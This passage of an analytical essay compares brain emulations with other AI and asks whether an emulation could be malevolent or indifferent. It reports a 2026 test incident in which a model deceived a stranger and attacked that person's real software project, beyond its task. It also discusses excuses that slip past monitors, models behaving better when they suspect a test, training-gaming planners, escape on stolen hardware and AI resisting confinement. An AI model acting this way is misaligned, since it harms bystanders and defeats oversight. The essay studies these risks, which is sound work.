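The last emulation can feel concern and used to feel it for her keepers. They have run painful tests on her for a year and ignored her when she asked them to stop. One night she locks the director in the server hall, where the heat injures him badly.

If the prisoner hurt the director only to escape, and used no more force than she needed, she isn't malevolent on either view, because she would gladly have got out without hurting him. If she wanted him to suffer, she meets the usual narrow definition of malevolence, which is wanting harm for its own sake, but not Hume's, which also requires that the desire be unprovoked. On the narrow view, then, a mistreated prisoner can be malevolent while the emulation that suffocated two sleeping people for extra chips is not. Hume's condition avoids this awkward result and matches the way most people use the word. They might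 call the prisoner vengeful, but they would probably want to know what the director had done before they called her malevolent.

Her anger also differs from malice in what could end it. She resents the director, which makes sense only if she expected better of him. According to Strawson, asking for forgiveness is partly admitting that others could rightly resent one's attitude, and partly giving that attitude up. If the director apologised sincerely and released her, she might no longer want him to suffer. An apology wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted him to be miserable for the pleasure of comparing themselves with him, and it would mean nothing to a mind that didn't care what he thought of it.

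The law makes some allowance for this. Provocation can prevent a finding of implied malice in California, and the Model Penal Code reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer acted under extreme emotional disturbance for which there was a reasonable explanation. But provocation doesn't excuse everything. Paul Formosa argues that some evil actions come from anger or fear. It would be hard to defend the emulation if she kept the director alive to torture him for a year.

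Long mistreatment might also leave her callous rather than angry. Watson discusses the murderer Robert Alton Harris, whose family remembered him as an affectionate, good-hearted boy. They said an abusive mother and harsh treatment in correctional institutions had turned him into a malicious killer. His history doesn't make his crimes less terrible, but it complicates the blame, because many readers feel sorry for the boy even though the man horrifies them. Keepers who mistreated an emulation for years could produce a similar case, and would be partly responsible for it.

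The wide view applies to the keepers too. If they knew she was in pain and gave it no weight because the results were interesting, they behaved like the callous landlord. They could defend themselves only if the research was important enough to justify what they did to her and they had no gentler way to conduct it.

### A mind that has never suffered

Every emulation of an adult remembers pain. One that leaves its keeper to suffocate has probably choked on something or held its breath underwater for too long, so it has some idea of what is happening to him. A mind that had never felt anything could know that people struggle when they can't breathe and would do almost anything to breathe again, but it wouldn't know from its own experience why they mind so much.

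Watson considers Psychlops, a very simple imaginary creature that Talbert describes. It can judge that a tasty thing is worth eating, but it can make hardly any other kind of judgment. Watson says that if it killed and ate a person, it would be ferocious rather than malicious. He thinks human psychopaths are different because they live among other people as relatives and colleagues, and are intelligent enough to take up attitudes towards them. An intelligent mind without feelings would fall somewhere between Psychlops and a human psychopath. It might understand human relationships as well as any psychopath does, but like Psychlops, it would have no experience of grief.

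McGinn argues in *The Uniformity of Evil* that people do evil because they know what good is and destroy it for that reason, so the harm animals do doesn't come from evil motives. If he is right, a mind that had never found anything good or bad might be unable to do evil in this sense, however many people it killed. Levy's argument also fits such a mind better than the nurse's copy, because such a mind would have had to learn the rules against causing pain without ever having found pain bad.

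One objection is that a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody would excuse one of them for breaking someone's arm. But they know fear and grief, so they can work out roughly what they are inflicting. A mind with no bad experiences of any kind would have nothing comparable to reason from. It might still be blameworthy on Talbert's account, which makes blame depend on how an agent weighs reasons. It could judge that a person's death was no reason to change its plans, and the person's family might see that as contempt.

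A machine that is neither happy nor unhappy couldn't feel the kind of malice Hume describes, because it couldn't feel better by comparing itself with others. A programmer could still give it the goal of making people suffer, and it might pursue that goal more persistently than any sadist. People would naturally call the machine malevolent, but any hatred involved would be the programmer's.

Indifference seems more blameworthy in an ordinary emulation than in a mind that has never felt anything. The emulation knows that its own pain matters to it, and has every reason to think that the keeper's pain matters to him in the same way. This knowledge doesn't guarantee concern for others, since psychopaths also know that their own pain matters to them. But the emulation can't excuse its indifference by saying it doesn't know what suffering is like, as a mind that had never suffered perhaps could.

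## Is the risk specific to emulation or common to AI?

Much of the danger of an emulation comes from its being software, so other AI systems share it. Unlike them, an emulation has a human past, which could make it safer or more dangerous depending on whose past it is. The table compares an emulation with a brain-like AI, which would learn and plan as the brain does without copying a particular person, and with an imitation-trained model such as a language model.

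| Feature | Emulation | Brain-like AI | Imitation-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Easy, but each copy needs about 20,000 chips | Easy, and perhaps very cheap | Easy, at 8 to 16 chips a copy |
| Speed | About five times human speed on today's chips | Unknown | Already writes much faster than people |
| Conflict over resources and shutdown | Likely if its keepers might delete it | Likely if it has long-term goals | Possible, especially after training on tasks |
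| Resentment and ambition | Inherited from the original | No resentment by default, but it may seek power as a means | Imitated, perhaps only in words |
| Concern for people | Inherited, if the copying worked | None unless its makers build it in | Learned from human examples, with gaps |
| Claim to moral standing | Strong | Disputed | Disputed |
| Inspection | Keepers can record every simulated cell, but nobody designed the brain | Makers know the design but not what it has learned | The same, though it also writes out some of its reasoning |

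For now, copying is a bigger worry with language models than with emulations. The chips that run one emulated person could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading model, according to estimates in the sceptical 2026 memo on emulation. A short report that costs a few cents from the model would cost about a million times as much from the emulation.

Conflict over resources doesn't require a human mind either. A program only needs a goal it couldn't reach if it were shut down. Salib and Goldstein developed their account of such conflicts for AIs that aren't copies of people.

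Resentment is a risk more specific to emulation. The designers of a brain-like AI could leave out the drives behind it, as Byrnes would, but people who copy a brain get whatever drives it has. A language model trained on angry letters and prison memoirs might produce something similar if somebody confined it, but it is much less clear that it would stay resentful for months. An emulation could, simply because somebody had wronged it. But it may also inherit a conscience, which nobody yet knows how to build from scratch.

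### Why sooner might be safer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and what policy could do about them. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens. Broadly, they thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are still slow, because its effects would be more gradual.

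Suppose the first emulation arrives when there is only enough spare computing power to run 20. People would have some time to see how those 20 behave before there was enough to run 20,000. If the first emulation arrived decades later, with a thousand times as much computing power available, 20,000 could be running within weeks.

This advice has become harder to follow since 2014. According to a forecast in the sceptical memo, the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 100 million two years later. Companies are buying these chips to run AI, but an emulation could use them too. If emulation is still decades away, hardware may no longer be scarce when it arrives.

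Eckersley and Sandberg were less sure of their other suggestion about timing, which they said depends more on the scenario. They suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. If laboratories already had a thousand scans in storage when somebody learned how to run one, a thousand different people could start at about the same time, and no single person's copies would have a long head start. This is slightly at odds with their preference for a gradual beginning.

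The risk also depends heavily on whether computing power is easy to steal. If owners can protect their processors, an emulation that escaped its box would need somebody to pay for its next computer, and its copies could multiply only as fast as the money came in. If processors are easy to steal, it could spread across other people's machines. A government could also use stolen processors to run stolen copies of a rival's best scientist. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if processors can be protected, and more likely to destabilise world politics if they are easy to steal.

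Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing the methods of emulation should make it safer if people can secure the computers it runs on, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They lean towards thinking such security is possible, and tentatively recommend open research with free software.

This risk doesn't depend on the program being a person, and at present it is greater for language models. A thief might find the 16 suitable chips needed to run a language model in one company's server room. An emulation would need more than a thousand times as many, connected closely enough to stay synchronised, and the owner of a datacentre that size would presumably notice. Cheaper hardware or a successful distillation would make emulations easier to hide, but an escaped language model could exploit weak security long before then.

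### Trouble on the way to an emulation

The opponent of emulation research whose 2026 argument was discussed earlier fears the finished person less than the partial emulations that researchers would have to make first. The writer uses "partial emulation" broadly, to include a very accurate model of a single neuron and even the tools and knowledge for making one.

The argument starts from the point that some parts of the brain are harder to emulate than others. Wiring is easier to record than chemistry, and a neuron's behavior over a millisecond is easier to model than its behavior over a week. Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce some of the brain's functions years before they can reproduce all of them, and the early ones may include whatever lets people learn and invent. AI companies are very good at turning such discoveries into products, and they have no use for the rest of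 the person. The writer thinks that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a project that makes real progress will most likely get stuck in that range.

The writer considers several ways around this and doubts them all. A project could keep everything secret until it had emulated a whole person, but leaks would be hard to prevent in such a large, long effort. It could copy a brain atom by atom without trying to understand it, but this is so impractical that the researchers would soon look for simplifications, which would require learning how the parts work. Or it could leave out the slow processes behind learning, but the writer thinks the result would be only about as useful as a language model.

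At least one company, Flourish, is trying to do what the writer fears. It has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The argument has less support from history, since the writer concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from brain research into AI so far. The writer attributes this to the limited progress of neuroscience, but the reason may instead be that AI companies don't need much from brains.

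A researcher who mostly agrees with the opponent still wants much more work on the brain's wiring. This researcher thinks scientists have already studied small pieces of the cortex so thoroughly that a complete map would tell AI companies little about how the cortex learns. Much less is known about the regions behind human drives, which contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A map that showed where to look for compassion could save a lot of time. The opponent replies that people who fund safety research have a poor record of predicting which projects will speed up AI.

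If the researcher is right, partial emulations could be dangerous or helpful, depending on which part of the brain's workings they reproduce. A company with a working model of how the cortex learns might build a brain-like AI without social instincts. Adding a working model of compassion might supply some of those instincts.

The sceptical memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists would speed up AI by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. But this is an expected value, so it is compatible with a small chance of disaster. Suppose the $100 million had a one in a thousand chance of uncovering a method that brought dangerous AI forward by three years, and otherwise made no difference. The expected acceleration would be 1.1 days, close to the memo's estimate, and the opponent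 would still have good reason to worry.

The memo does not make a strong case for emulation research, however. It estimates that the same money would shorten the wait between human-level AI and an emulation by only about nine days. It also expects human-level AI to arrive well before emulation. If so, partial emulations may come too late to accelerate much.

Salamon hopes that emulated researchers would make AI safer, but she doesn't think a world of emulations would be a stable end state. Emulation research could give AI companies a new method or produce emulated people who design the next AI. Either way, much of its effect on everyone else would come through AI systems that aren't copies of any person.

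### Would a good imitator be safe?

A model trained to imitate humans might inherit some human restraint without anyone scanning a brain. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very probably not destroy humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. A program that gained such control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Training pushes the program to be indistinguishable from people, so this behaviour should become less likely as the program improves.

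Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and asks a human demonstrator what to do less and less often as it learns. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. This gives little assurance of safety if the demonstrator would have been likely to cause harm.

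Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a planner that develops inside the imitator and pursues its own aims. Yudkowsky, for example, objects that a program must be able to plan in order to imitate people who plan, and that a good planner will discover the advantages of controlling humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting a plan is different from carrying it out. To imitate a businesswoman ordering computers, the program may have to work out which emails would get them delivered, but no computers arrive unless something sends the emails. The program also has to reproduce human planning, which is fairly good, a bit lazy, and seldom involves taking over the world to ensure a delivery.

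A subtler objection is that the planner might behave well during training so that its aims are left unchanged, then act on them after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that, during training, such a planner would only approve the output of whatever part was really predicting people. This approval would add nothing to the predictions, so training should replace the planner with something that improves them. They also see little reason for the planner to think its actions could affect the world outside the calculation, since none would have done so yet. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

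Gwern suggested another route, in which a model comes to treat its own actions as part of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that the people who write such stories don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of their writing wouldn't contain a plan that works. This answers the worry about world domination well, but not the worry about smaller crimes, which many writers know how to describe accurately.

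David Krueger objects that a program might learn to "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve it as a human would", because the first may be a simpler description of people's behaviour. But the training data are full of half-hearted efforts and mistakes, and Cohen and Hutter think an advanced learner would notice them.

The most damaging objection came from a reader who agrees with the conclusion. No human has taken control of humanity, but none has been able to, so this is little evidence of what people would do if they could. The reader would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent if they could get away with it. At one in ten, a random group of 20 people has an 88% chance of including at least one who would. Another reader replies that someone with $10 million already has little reason to take risks for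 more, and that a conqueror would want people left alive to admire them. Both readers expect very few people to want humanity to die out, but rulers can do enormous harm without wanting that.

This objection applies to an emulation too. A faithful copy would do what its original would have done in the same position, but no human has ever been in that position.

Imitators also have a commercial drawback. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. It proposes instead having a model predict what people would do under some condition that has never held, which could produce work no existing human has done. Even that could not exceed what some conceivable human might manage. A company that wants a more capable model will probably reward it for results.

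Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that developers train all the leading language models like this, with a penalty for moving too far from what the original imitator would do. A simplified version of the score for an action is

score = reward − β × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the trained model takes the action, q is the probability the imitator gives it, and β sets how much the penalty matters. Suppose β is 1, a harmful shortcut earns a reward of 10, and doing what the imitator would do earns nothing. If the imitator thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a person would take the shortcut, a model that always takes it incurs a penalty of about 6.9 and still comes out 3.1 ahead. If the imitator had put the chance at one in a billion, the penalty would be 20.7 and the shortcut wouldn't be worth it.

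A sensible predictor is rarely that certain about what people would do in a situation it has never seen. This is a serious problem for the penalty because developers need it most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it isn't a reliable safeguard. Two of them also wrote the paper defending imitation, so they evidently don't think its argument for safety applies to the models people use.

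### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used deception to try to compromise a stranger's software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody came to real harm.

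The model had often written that the stranger was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this mistake explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the stranger was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the target.

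After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked just as often as before, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers then inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but the prohibition clearly reduced attacks more than the evidence that a real person would suffer did.

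This looks a lot like indifference, because the model could recognise the harm and gave it no visible weight. But the model also made excuses. For example, it decided that the stranger must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect motivated reasoning. Someone with no concern for strangers would hardly need an excuse, so the model may have had some concern but put the task first. The excuses could also be a habit of phrasing picked up in training.

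The problem occurs in models from more than one company. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers just asked whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in only three models. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

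The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, which never attacked in these tests. It also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of testing. The explanation matters because better training should carry over to ordinary use, but a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not when it is confident nobody is watching.

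None of these models is an emulated human, and Mythos 5 had no apparent grudge against the stranger. It was trying to finish a task, and using somebody else's project was a way to do that. The premises about indifference and harm therefore don't depend on emulation, although these tests can't show how successful such a model would be against people trying to stop it.

### Is AI easier to inspect?

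According to the sceptical memo, language models deserve more trust than emulations, partly because researchers can inspect their inner workings better and will have tested them far more. The first reason is slightly unfair to emulations, because an emulation would also be a program, and its keepers could record every simulated neuron. They would have great trouble interpreting the recording, but language models are hard to interpret too, because they learn most of what they do in ways that nobody designed.

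The memo's case is stronger on testing. Järviniemi and colleagues could replay the same moment many times with small changes. At $40,000 an hour, 25 one-hour runs of an emulation would cost $1 million, and each would probably mean deceiving a person about her situation. AI companies also have far more behaviour to study. In four incidents, a faulty set-up connected Claude to the open internet during tests. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for signs of other incidents, and it found none of similar or worse severity.

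But more evidence isn't always more reliable. Mythos 5 gave the right answers to direct questions and then did the opposite, so an interview would have been a poor guide to its conduct. Reading its reasoning might not have helped much either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar conduct in the earlier incidents, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff discovered the July incident when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. That method doesn't require insight into a mind, and it would work equally well on an emulation.

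Some models are also getting harder to test. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that they couldn't be confident in the results. An emulation would also be hard to test, because it would know it was in a box.

The keepers of an emulated nurse would, however, have evidence that no AI company has, because they could draw on decades of the original nurse's behaviour, most of it from times when nobody was testing her. That record comes entirely from ordinary human life, so it may not show how she would behave with a thousand copies of herself, but it is much better evidence of character than good behaviour during a test. The memo is probably right that tests would be easier to run on an AI, but the July results suggest that it overstates how much those tests can settle.

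### Moral standing

An emulated adult would have about as strong a claim to moral standing as any machine could. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy. Unlike a language model, an emulated human has a natural comparison in the original person, who would object to being shut in a box for reasons anyone can understand.

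Even so, at least one company, Anthropic, has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. On 8 October 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The rule covers only extreme cases and doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026). A similar rule would do little to protect a mind in a box, because most of what its keepers did to it would count as research.

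Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because, he says, models trained to treat their own welfare as important will become very hard to control (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, TechSpot, December 2026).

This second argument could be right even if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness. A model that believed its confinement was an injustice would have a reason to resist it, whether or not it felt anything. But developers have some choice about what they teach a model to believe about itself. An emulated nurse would already believe that her welfare mattered, and most people would probably agree. Her keepers could change her belief only by editing her mind.
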